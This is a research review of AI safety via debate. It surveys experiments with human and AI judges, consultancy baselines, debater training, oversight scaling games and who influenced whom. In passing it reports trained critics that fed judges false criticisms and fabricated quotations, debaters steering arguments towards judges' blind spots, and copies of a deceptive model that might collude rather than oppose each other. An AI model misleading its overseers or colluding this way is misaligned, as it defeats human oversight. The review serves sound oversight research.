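The biggest gap is the lack of experiments with people. In May 2025, the alignment team wanted someone to test prover-estimator debate with human participants or current AI systems, and to study whether obfuscated arguments appear in practice and how best to put questions to human judges. AISI doesn't seem to have published its own human debate experiment since, so a developer completing the safety case today would have to rely on other institutions for evidence about human judges.

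## Do experiments with other tasks and judges confirm that debate helps?

Experiments with other tasks and judges partly confirm that debate helps. Judges usually do better after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser who is wrong half of the time, and this is now true of questions unrelated to stories too. Debate's advantage over other kinds of help is smaller and less reliable, and some researchers found none. The results seem to depend mostly on whether the debaters have something useful to tell the judge and whether the judge can use it.

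### Debates without a judge

Many papers with "debate" in the title are about *multi-agent debate*, in which models discuss a question to improve the answer and don't have to convince a weaker judge, so they aren't evidence either way on whether debate helps such a judge.

In *MADA-RL* (2026), a recent example, several models answer a question, and then a critic model reads their answers and gives its own. Training scores the critic relative to the other models, so it learns to be right where they fail. If a quarter of their answers are right, a critic that is right gains 2 × (1 − 0.25) = 1.5 points, and a critic that is wrong loses 0.5.

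Calculating this score requires the correct answer, so the method can't train a model on questions that nobody can check. It also has no judge that a clever model could fool. Good results from multi-agent debate may be useful for other reasons, but they provide little evidence about whether debate helps people supervise AI.

### Judges who already have an opinion

NYU's judges knew nothing about the stories and had no reason to care who won. Michael and colleagues listed this as a limitation and warned that debate might work differently when judges have strong views or the question is political.

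*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19. Half of the 14 authors worked at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the others included researchers at Google and Scale AI, where Julian Michael of the NYU study now worked. The team chose 68 judges from 650 candidates. Half of the judges held mainstream beliefs about the pandemic and half held sceptical ones. They decided whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks.

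In debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, and the judge could question either of them. In consultancy, one copy defended an answer that was correct half the time. The judges completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies, and gave an answer before and after each one.

| Judges | Debate: accuracy before and after | Consultancy: accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
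| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Judges were right 10 percentage points more often after a debate than after consultancy. About two of those points came from the debate group, by chance, being slightly more accurate before hearing any arguments. Among sceptics, this initial advantage accounts for more than half of the 4.7-point difference, which wasn't statistically significant.

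Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Mainstream judges' much larger advantage with debate over consultancy, 15.2 points, comes from how badly they did in consultancy. When a consultant argued against a mainstream judge's correct answer, the judge abandoned it about 60% of the time. Debate therefore also protected judges from persuasive arguments for wrong answers.

This is good evidence that debate can work on people with opinions, but the judges still lacked information that the debaters had. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o reference sources to cite, so some of the benefit may have come from judges hearing about the evidence, as it did with the hidden stories. They also tested debate on claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

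### Mirror life and supersonic aircraft

Carro and colleagues published a larger study of human judges in October 2026. They work mainly at universities and research institutes in Argentina and Europe. A Brazilian centre for AI governance and the Kairos Pathfinder programme paid for the work, and a prize from Zurich AI Safety provided credits for Anthropic's models.

The researchers wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten technologies that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair with no special source to consult. The researchers split the 507 participants among five versions of the experiment, and each participant saw only one debate or consultancy.

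In the basic version, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. These percentages correspond to 38 and 53 correct answers from 92 people. In the consultancy group, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

Carro and colleagues found a statistically significant change in people's answers (p = 0.028), and the debates corrected many more beliefs than they reversed. But the 16-point gain is weaker evidence of accurate judging than it looks, because the debate group started well below the 50% that people would get by tossing a coin. If they had ignored the debate and tossed one, their accuracy would still have risen by almost 9 points on average. With 92 people, the margin of error on the final figure is about 10 points either way, so we can't be confident that judges did better than chance after the debate.

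### Did the lesson carry over?

In another version, Carro and colleagues asked whether a debate could correct a broader misunderstanding. Suppose someone who believes that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed reads a debate about American policy in the 1970s, in which one side says that the government restricted an existing market. The researchers then ask whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Someone who learned from the debate that these aircraft carried passengers should be more likely to answer correctly.

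Judges were right 50.6% of the time on the first question and 58.4% on the later one. Carro and colleagues concluded that the benefit appeared to carry over, because the final accuracy was almost the same as in the basic version. But the result was not statistically significant, and their interval of 49% to 67% is consistent with no benefit.

The reported p-value of 1.0 doesn't prove that there was no effect, because the researchers adjusted their p-values for the number of tests they ran, which can raise the p-value of a weak result to 1. The comparison with the basic version is also inconclusive, since the difference could plausibly be anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other. The experiment was too small to tell whether people had learned something general.

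The researchers also combined the answers of several judges. Votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3% of the time after the debate, up from 45.8% before. They ran this analysis on answers they had already collected, so the result needs a separate test. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards.

### A harder baseline

Both of these studies compared debate with consultancy, which is easy to beat because the adviser is wrong half of the time.

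*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) used a version of open consultancy, in which the AI gives the answer it thinks is correct. The questions covered law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers. Gabriel Recchia led the work at Modulo Research, a small company, with support from Open Philanthropy and the Good Ventures Foundation.

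In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered four questions each with help from a chatbot. Half of them also saw one argument for each answer. This group was right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who only had the chatbot. But the chatbot alone was right 75% of the time, so people who read both sides would have done at least as well by simply agreeing with it.

These debates were as short as those in NYU's unsuccessful first study, so we can't infer much from the result about longer ones. Recchia and colleagues then tested checklists instead of debate. They gave 106 freelancers about 20 minutes to research each of GPT-4's answers, and gave half the freelancers a checklist, also written by GPT-4. The checklists didn't help. People with a checklist were right 73% of the time and people without one 74%.

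More worryingly, the research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. Some participants said they had found nothing to contradict the AI, so it was probably right. A judge who knows which answer an AI prefers, and that it is usually right, might start a debate with the same bias. Hiding the AI's preferred answer would help, but this isn't always possible. For example, everyone knows what an AI will say if the question is whether it is safe to release.

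Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with an advanced model acting as an open consultant. Neither the COVID-19 study nor the October 2026 one is such a test. So there is fairly good evidence that debate helps people more than an adviser who lies half the time, but not that it helps them more than an adviser who is usually right.

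This gap may matter less than it seems. DeepMind's 2024 experiments showed that judges who listen to a usually correct adviser can score well without noticing its mistakes. A good test would separately measure how often the judge notices that the AI is wrong.

### When the judge can see everything

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal ran a test of this kind with AI judges. Elasky and Nakasako work at Palaestra Research, and Goyal is independent. Coefficient Giving funded them, and the AI company Thinking Machines gave credits.

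The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The judge could see the whole problem and a stronger model's answer, and had to decide whether the answer was correct. In debate, a critic also said whether it agreed with the answer and why. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the stronger model defended its own answer, so no model had to lie.

The researchers tried five pairs of models. Debate helped in three, including both pairs on the logic puzzles, and made no measurable difference in the other two. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well it recognises correct and wrong answers. The gains ranged from 7 to 16 points, although rewording the judge's instructions cut the gain for the successful programming pair from 14 points to 7.

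A reader discussing *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the researchers' own account of the project, warned that this measure can mislead. Suppose half the answers are correct and the judge guesses at random. A judge that calls half of them correct scores 0.50, but one that calls 90% correct scores only 0.40. Consultancy makes judges more agreeable, so debate could look better just by making them less agreeable.

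However, this probably doesn't explain the result. In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct answers they rejected stayed about the same. A judge that had only become more suspicious would have rejected more correct answers too. The researchers did accept another of the reader's criticisms, that their debates weren't really adversarial because the critic could agree with the answer.

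Elasky and colleagues attributed the two failures to the critic in those pairs being no better than the judge at telling whether an answer was right, and to the judges no longer checking the answers once there was a critic to listen to. For example, one judge relied on what the critic said instead of testing it. It had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of the consultancy verdicts it got right, but in only 16–31% of the debate verdicts it got right.

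This explanation is useful, but it rests on five pairs of models, and the two problems always appeared together, so we don't know whether a good critic would still help a lazy judge. A June 2026 update to *When does debate help a weak judge?* added a mathematics task and gave a simpler summary of the pattern, which is that debate helps when the judge is above some level of ability. In 2019, Irving and Askell had guessed that a similar threshold might exist for people.

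Carro and colleagues' results with AI judges were less encouraging. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after a debate, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that wasn't quite statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models already answered most questions correctly without a debate, so a debate could correct few mistakes, and the dishonest side had many chances to mislead them.

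The researchers also instructed AI judges to hold false beliefs and checked whether debate would correct them. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after, while Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 3.5% to 20.2%. The instructions told the models to answer from an assigned point of view but to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, so a model that kept its answer may just have been following the first part. Rahman and colleagues also gave AI judges human-like beliefs, and those judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, more often than people. Carro and colleagues have therefore shown that debate doesn't reliably help AI judges, but their title's claim that weaker AI models don't correct their judgments is too strong.

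### What happens when debaters train to win?

All of these debaters were ordinary models instructed to debate. The 2018 proposal was to train debaters by rewarding them for winning, which could make them either more informative or more misleading.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael at NYU trained a version of Llama, Meta's open model, by having it debate itself about the QuALITY stories. The judge was also a language model and couldn't see the story. It became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning, which Anthropic's 2023 training experiment hadn't shown.

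The group trained a judge whose confidence better matched its accuracy, to avoid the overly trusting kind that Michael had criticised in an earlier study. The group also added new kinds of consultancy. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael said that debate was still the only method in which stronger debaters led to significantly more accurate judgments. But the judge again couldn't see the story, so the debaters may have learned mainly to find better quotes.

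Experiments without a hidden text give conflicting results about what training adds. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* describes a less demanding substitute for training. A model writes up to ten versions of its argument, and the researchers keep the one that does best in the debate. They can do this for only one of the debaters. According to a summary of the results by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, adding a critic made the answers more accurate, but a critic optimised to win was hardly better than an ordinary one.

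If so, most of the adversarial training in the original proposal might be unnecessary. But in their own early trials, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic, and they concluded that the two sides have to train together. The results may differ because long training can teach a model to make arguments it would almost never have made by itself, while picking the best of ten arguments can't.

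Training can also teach a critic to mislead the judge. Kenton and colleagues describe another team's experiment, on easier mathematics problems, in which the model's answers improved but its critic learned to make false criticisms that the judge believed. When they weakened their own judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, their critic made up quotations and wrote in capital letters. Letting the first debater reply kept the judge more accurate, although that debater started using capital letters too.

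In all of these cases, the debaters were learning what works on a particular judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a basic problem with debate, because what persuades a judge may not be true. Kenton and colleagues' results give some support to both sides, since their weakened judge was easy to mislead, but the answers still improved more with a critic than without one. That may be enough for a company that only wants better answers, but not for someone who needs to rely on the judge's verdict.

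### How large a gap can debate bridge?

Debate needs debaters who know more than the judge, but it isn't obvious how much more. Joshua Engels and three colleagues measured this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), using games in which a "Houdini" tries to get past a "Guard" that supervises it. In the debate game, two Houdinis argued about questions from TruthfulQA, which are designed to elicit common misconceptions, and the Guard judged.

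More capable Guards were right more often, but more capable Houdinis did no better or worse, presumably because each faced an equally persuasive opponent. Engels and colleagues also tried three other games, including one that involved finding hidden flaws in code. For a given difference in ability, the overseer had the best chance of success in debate, but in every game its chance fell as the overseen system became stronger.

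This ranking depends on how the researchers designed each game. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that experiments on debate generally don't carry over to other methods, which makes fair comparisons hard. Engels and colleagues also assumed that the debaters would really oppose each other, which two copies of a deceptive system might not do.

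Together with Elasky and colleagues' results, this suggests that debate works best when the critic is moderately better than the judge. A critic that is no better has nothing to add, but if the judge is too weak, it can't check what the critic says. Carro and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their AI judges. But their human judges, who were presumably furthest behind the debaters, seemed to benefit, so the size of the gap may not fully explain when debate helps.

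Whether the judge lacks facts or skill probably matters more. In every study where debate clearly helped human judges, the debaters knew facts that the judges didn't, either about what happened in a story or about what scientists had found out about COVID-19. People can often use a fact once somebody points it out. The evidence on whether debate helps when the judge lacks skill, as in programming and logic, is mixed and comes almost entirely from AI judges.

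Debate may also need debaters who know different things. Young (2026) argues mathematically in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* that debate's advantage over feedback from a single AI depends on how much the two debaters' knowledge differs. In most of these experiments, the debaters were copies of one model, so they had the same knowledge and could miss the same mistakes.

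## Whose questions and methods did later debate research adopt?

Later researchers took many of their experimental methods from universities, but most of their questions from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and AISI. DeepMind tested debate largely as NYU had, at least at first. When university researchers explained the purpose of their studies in 2026, they usually cited a problem that someone at a company or AISI had posed.

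### What DeepMind took from NYU

Kenton and colleagues borrowed heavily from earlier work for DeepMind's 2024 experiments. They took consultancy from NYU's 2023 study. Wherever they could, they based their procedures and instructions to the models on those of Khan and colleagues, who had taken consultancy and the hidden story from NYU. Three of DeepMind's nine sets of questions came from datasets built by the NYU group that worked on debate.

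One of the three was QuALITY, which the DeepMind researchers said they included partly to allow comparison with existing work. They still thought it was too narrow a test of debate.

NYU, Khan and colleagues, and the UCLA-led study of COVID-19 claims all used consultancy as a baseline, which makes their results easier to compare. All three found that people judged about ten percentage points more accurately after debate than after consultancy. But the main weakness of this baseline is that it is easy to beat.

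DeepMind could probably have come up with the consultancy comparison without NYU, since it is fairly obvious and OpenAI had planned something similar in 2019. NYU offered a version that had already been tried on people, with published results.

By 2026, Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind had dropped the stories, the assigned answers and consultancy. Their training experiment compared debate with ordinary training by an AI judge. They wanted to test whether debate stops a model from learning to fool its judge, and consultancy isn't much use for that.

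### GPQA, a debate testbed that became an exam

The NYU group's most widely used product is probably GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof QA"), a set of science questions released in late 2023. David Rein led the work. Bowman explained that the group needed it because debates about stories can't run long. The debaters quote from the story in every turn, so the judge can eventually read all of it and ignore the arguments. The stories are also on the web, so researchers have to keep judges offline.

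The team asked people with PhD-level training in biology, chemistry or physics to write hard multiple-choice questions about their own subfields. It checked that another specialist in the subfield could answer them, and that experts from other fields mostly couldn't, even after searching online for half an hour or more. One of Bowman's examples was a chemistry question that mentions a bright yellow product. A chemist may know which compound is yellow, but many papers about such compounds don't mention the colour.

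A careful judge could spend hours online on a GPQA question and still need the debaters. But the debaters have to know the answer, and in December 2023 GPT-4 with web search got only 39% of the questions right, when guessing among the four options would get 25%. Bowman said the group would run debates on GPQA once models were good enough.

AI companies soon began quoting GPQA scores when they released new models. The questions work well both for debate and as an exam because they have known answers that a model can't easily look up. Debate researchers have used GPQA much less. DeepMind included it in a 2024 study in two forms, one with an explanation that only the debaters could read and one without, but the judges were AI models. None of the main debate studies with human judges has used it.

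GPQA shows that debate research influenced work well beyond debate. It is weak evidence about whether debate itself was thriving, because most people who use GPQA don't need to know why NYU built it.

### How AISI used the human experiments

Buhl and colleagues treated the experiments with people as background in AISI's safety case. They cited NYU's studies when they reviewed earlier research and when they listed what remained to be done. The safety case itself is a diagram in which every claim eventually has to rest on evidence. To support the claim that human judges make few systematic errors, they suggested that a developer could run trial debates, but they cited no existing study.

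That was reasonable, since good results on questions about science fiction can't show that people will judge AI research well.

OpenAI's work from 2020 had more effect on the safety case, because Buhl and colleagues built it around a protocol meant to prevent obfuscated arguments. Beth Barnes, who had found that problem, gave them comments.

### A 2019 list, revised

UK AISI's call for research in cognitive science has a more direct link to OpenAI. AISI credited Irving and Askell's 2019 paper with inspiring a list of eight questions about human judges. Irving was AISI's chief scientist at the time, so he was partly citing his own work.

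Only the last of the eight questions is about debate. It is whether people can tell who is right when one copy of a strong model points out flaws in another's argument. The others include whether to give confident judges more weight, whether judges should talk to each other before deciding, and whether more time helps. For several of these, AISI pointed to psychology experiments, such as a 2018 study of how discussion improves a crowd's answers. The worry about human judges goes back to OpenAI, but many of the suggested remedies come from academic psychology.

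A second list, on trials of oversight methods with people, is closer to debate. Its suggestions for researchers are to design better experiments, with OpenAI's discoveries as the example, and to try cross-examination and prover-estimator debate with people. Another question is whether small changes in what people say can overturn the result. This question comes from the stability condition in the theory, and AISI knew of no earlier work on it.

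AISI recommended the NYU and UCLA-led studies as previous research, but it mostly learned from them what people had already tried, and its research questions came from elsewhere.

### From AISI to Buenos Aires

University researchers have started to answer some of these questions, including one about juries. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk about his work as the cognitive scientist on AISI's alignment team, Voudouris argued that debaters can steer an argument towards a judge's blind spots. As a partial remedy, he proposed "debate-by-jury", in which several people judge the same debate.

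A jury helps only if its members tend to make different mistakes, because majority voting makes a shared bias worse. If seven jurors each have an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right 71% of the time. But if a debater finds a question that fools most people, so that each juror has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right just 29% of the time.

Carro and colleagues, the group based mainly in Argentina and Europe, took up four of the open questions about juries from a 2026 paper by Voudouris and two colleagues. The questions concerned confidence, diversity, discussion, and juries that mix people with AI models. None of the researchers worked at AISI or a leading AI company.

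Their results with AI juries fit the warning about shared bias. In seven-member juries that mixed several models, accuracy rose from 58% to 64% after the members discussed the debate. In juries of seven copies of one model, accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, a drop that could easily be chance. In three-member juries of identical models, a judge outnumbered two to one gave up a right answer 26% of the time and corrected a wrong one 18% of the time. The jurors in the mixed juries also had different invented personalities, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped.

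Carro and colleagues took the consultancy method from NYU and asked what judges believed before the debate, as the UCLA-led study had. They also had both debaters write at the same time, as NYU and Khan and colleagues had, so that neither side gained from speaking last. The study took its questions about juries largely from AISI and its experimental design largely from universities.

### A question from 2019, tested at Brown

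Irving and Askell had worried that debaters would learn to exploit people's biases, and had called for tests of human judgment. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), all at Brown University, took up that call in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They had AI models debate who was guilty in four short detective stories, then rewrote one side's speeches to use a rhetorical trick: unnecessary length, jargon, logical fallacies, or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's opinion. The side with the trick was sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

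Each of 369 people judged one debate without having read the story. On average, the tricks moved judgments 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). None of the four tricks had a statistically significant effect by itself.

"Compromised" is a strong word for this result, because the tricks helped honest debaters as well as dishonest ones, and the researchers didn't test what happens when both sides use them. They also kept only rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges, so the average trick would probably have a smaller effect. On the other hand, they told the models which tricks to use, and a model trained for a long time to win might find better ones.

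People were also right more often when the honest side spoke first (63% of the time) than when it spoke second (41%). But the speaking order was fixed for each story, so this compares two stories with two others, and one pair may just have been easier. That makes the gap a weak reason to have both sides write at once.

### Who builds on whose theory?

Recent university work on debate theory starts from research by DeepMind and AISI. Li and colleagues, most of them at American universities, began with the class of problems that prover-estimator debate can handle and looked for better rules. One of them, Jonah Brown-Cohen, is at DeepMind and had helped invent prover-estimator debate. The CSIRO study of hidden messages also started from DeepMind's doubly-efficient debate.

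Independent researchers have drawn on work from the same institutions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky and colleagues related their experiments to DeepMind's "open" debate, in which one debater chooses its answer, and to AISI's safety case. They noted that they hadn't tested the whole safety case.

DeepMind and AISI also drew on older computer science. To work out how little of a debate a judge must read, Brown-Cohen and colleagues adapted a game that Mauricio Karchmer and Avi Wigderson had devised to study circuits. Suppose a circuit consists of AND and OR gates, and Alice says it outputs 0 while Bob says it outputs 1.

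An AND gate outputs 0 only if at least one of its inputs is 0, so at each AND gate Alice has to point to an input she says is 0. An OR gate outputs 1 only if at least one of its inputs is 1, so at each OR gate Bob has to point to an input he says is 1. They work backwards until they reach one of the circuit's original inputs, which the judge can look up. The judge reads one bit for each level of the circuit, plus that input.

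Li and colleagues also borrowed their measure of how delicate an argument is. It comes from existing research on how much of an untrusted proof a checker has to read. None of this earlier work was about AI safety, so a history that begins in 2018 leaves it out.

### The papers in order

The table lists 23 of the main debate papers. It leaves out work that is mainly about other methods, along with some smaller papers.

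| Year | Paper | Institutions, lead first | Type of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Irving and colleagues, original proposal | OpenAI | Theory, model study |
| 2019 | Irving and Askell, call for social scientists | OpenAI | Plan |
| 2020 | Barnes and colleagues, physics debates | OpenAI | Human study |
| 2020 | Barnes and Christiano, obfuscated arguments | OpenAI | Human study, theory |
| 2021 | None | | |
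| 2022 | Parrish and colleagues, one-turn and two-turn debates (two papers) | NYU, Stony Brook | Human studies |
| 2023 | Michael and colleagues, longer debates | NYU, Cohere | Human study |
| 2023 | Radhakrishnan, trained debaters | Anthropic | Model study |
| 2023 | Brown-Cohen and colleagues, doubly-efficient debate | Google DeepMind | Theory |
| 2024 | Khan and colleagues, persuasive debaters | UCL, Speechmatics, MATS, Anthropic, Redwood Research, FAR AI | Human and model study |
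| 2024 | Kenton and colleagues, nine tasks | Google DeepMind | Model study |
| 2024 | Arnesen, Rein and Michael, self-play training | NYU | Model study |
| 2025 | Buhl and colleagues, safety case | AISI, Centre for the Governance of AI, NYU | Plan |
| 2025 | Brown-Cohen and colleagues, prover-estimator debate | Google DeepMind, AISI | Theory |
| 2025 | Rahman and colleagues, COVID-19 claims | UCLA, Google, Scale AI and others | Human and model study |
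| 2026 | Brown-Cohen and colleagues, how little the judge must read | Google DeepMind, AISI, Haifa, Rutgers | Theory |
| 2026 | *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | Palaestra Research, independent | Model study |
| 2026 | Kenton and colleagues, debate training | Google DeepMind | Model study |
| 2026 | Holland and colleagues, hidden messages | CSIRO | Theory |
| 2026 | Li and colleagues, simpler protocol | UT Austin, UC Berkeley, Google DeepMind | Theory |
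| 2026 | Liu and colleagues, rhetorical tricks | Brown | Human study |
| 2026 | Carro and colleagues, prior beliefs and juries | Genoa, Buenos Aires and others | Human and model study |
| 2026 | Lechner and colleagues, learning through debate | Vector Institute, CORAL, McMaster, York | Theory |

The only empty year in the table is 2021. NYU released QuALITY that year, but as a reading comprehension test for models. Barnes was still discussing debate in public, though she had stopped working on it. The next experiment came from NYU in April 2022, 16 months after Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments. NYU had probably begun the work in 2021. Without NYU's papers, the gap in the table would last until late 2023.

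The institutions also did different kinds of work. After OpenAI stopped, universities led all seven of the studies with human judges, while DeepMind led every theory paper until 2026. (Modulo Research, a small company, also tried short debates on people, but mainly as preparation for its study of checklists.)

### What citations can't show

A citation may be only weak evidence of influence. Li and colleagues cited NYU's 2023 study among experiments showing that debate helps AI judges, although that study's judges were all human. They wouldn't have needed the study to design their protocol. Most researchers also don't explain why they chose a method, though DeepMind did give its reason for using QuALITY.

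Counting papers also gives more credit to groups that publish more. NYU wrote up its failures more often than Anthropic, which mostly left its own unpublished. Bowman called the research agenda he shared with Anthropic colleagues a "fork" of OpenAI's ideas, and its draft may have shaped experiments that never cited it. People at DeepMind wanted to work on debate for years before the company published any results. People at these companies may have been the first to think of some methods that seem to come from NYU.

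The biggest problem is that the institutions share so many people. Of the 23 papers, 15 have Irving, Brown-Cohen, Bowman or Julian Michael as an author. Irving has worked at OpenAI, DeepMind and AISI, and Bowman at NYU and Anthropic. If AISI took up a question from OpenAI, that may only be because Irving changed jobs. Of the eight papers without any of these four, three came from OpenAI or Anthropic, and the other five date from 2026.
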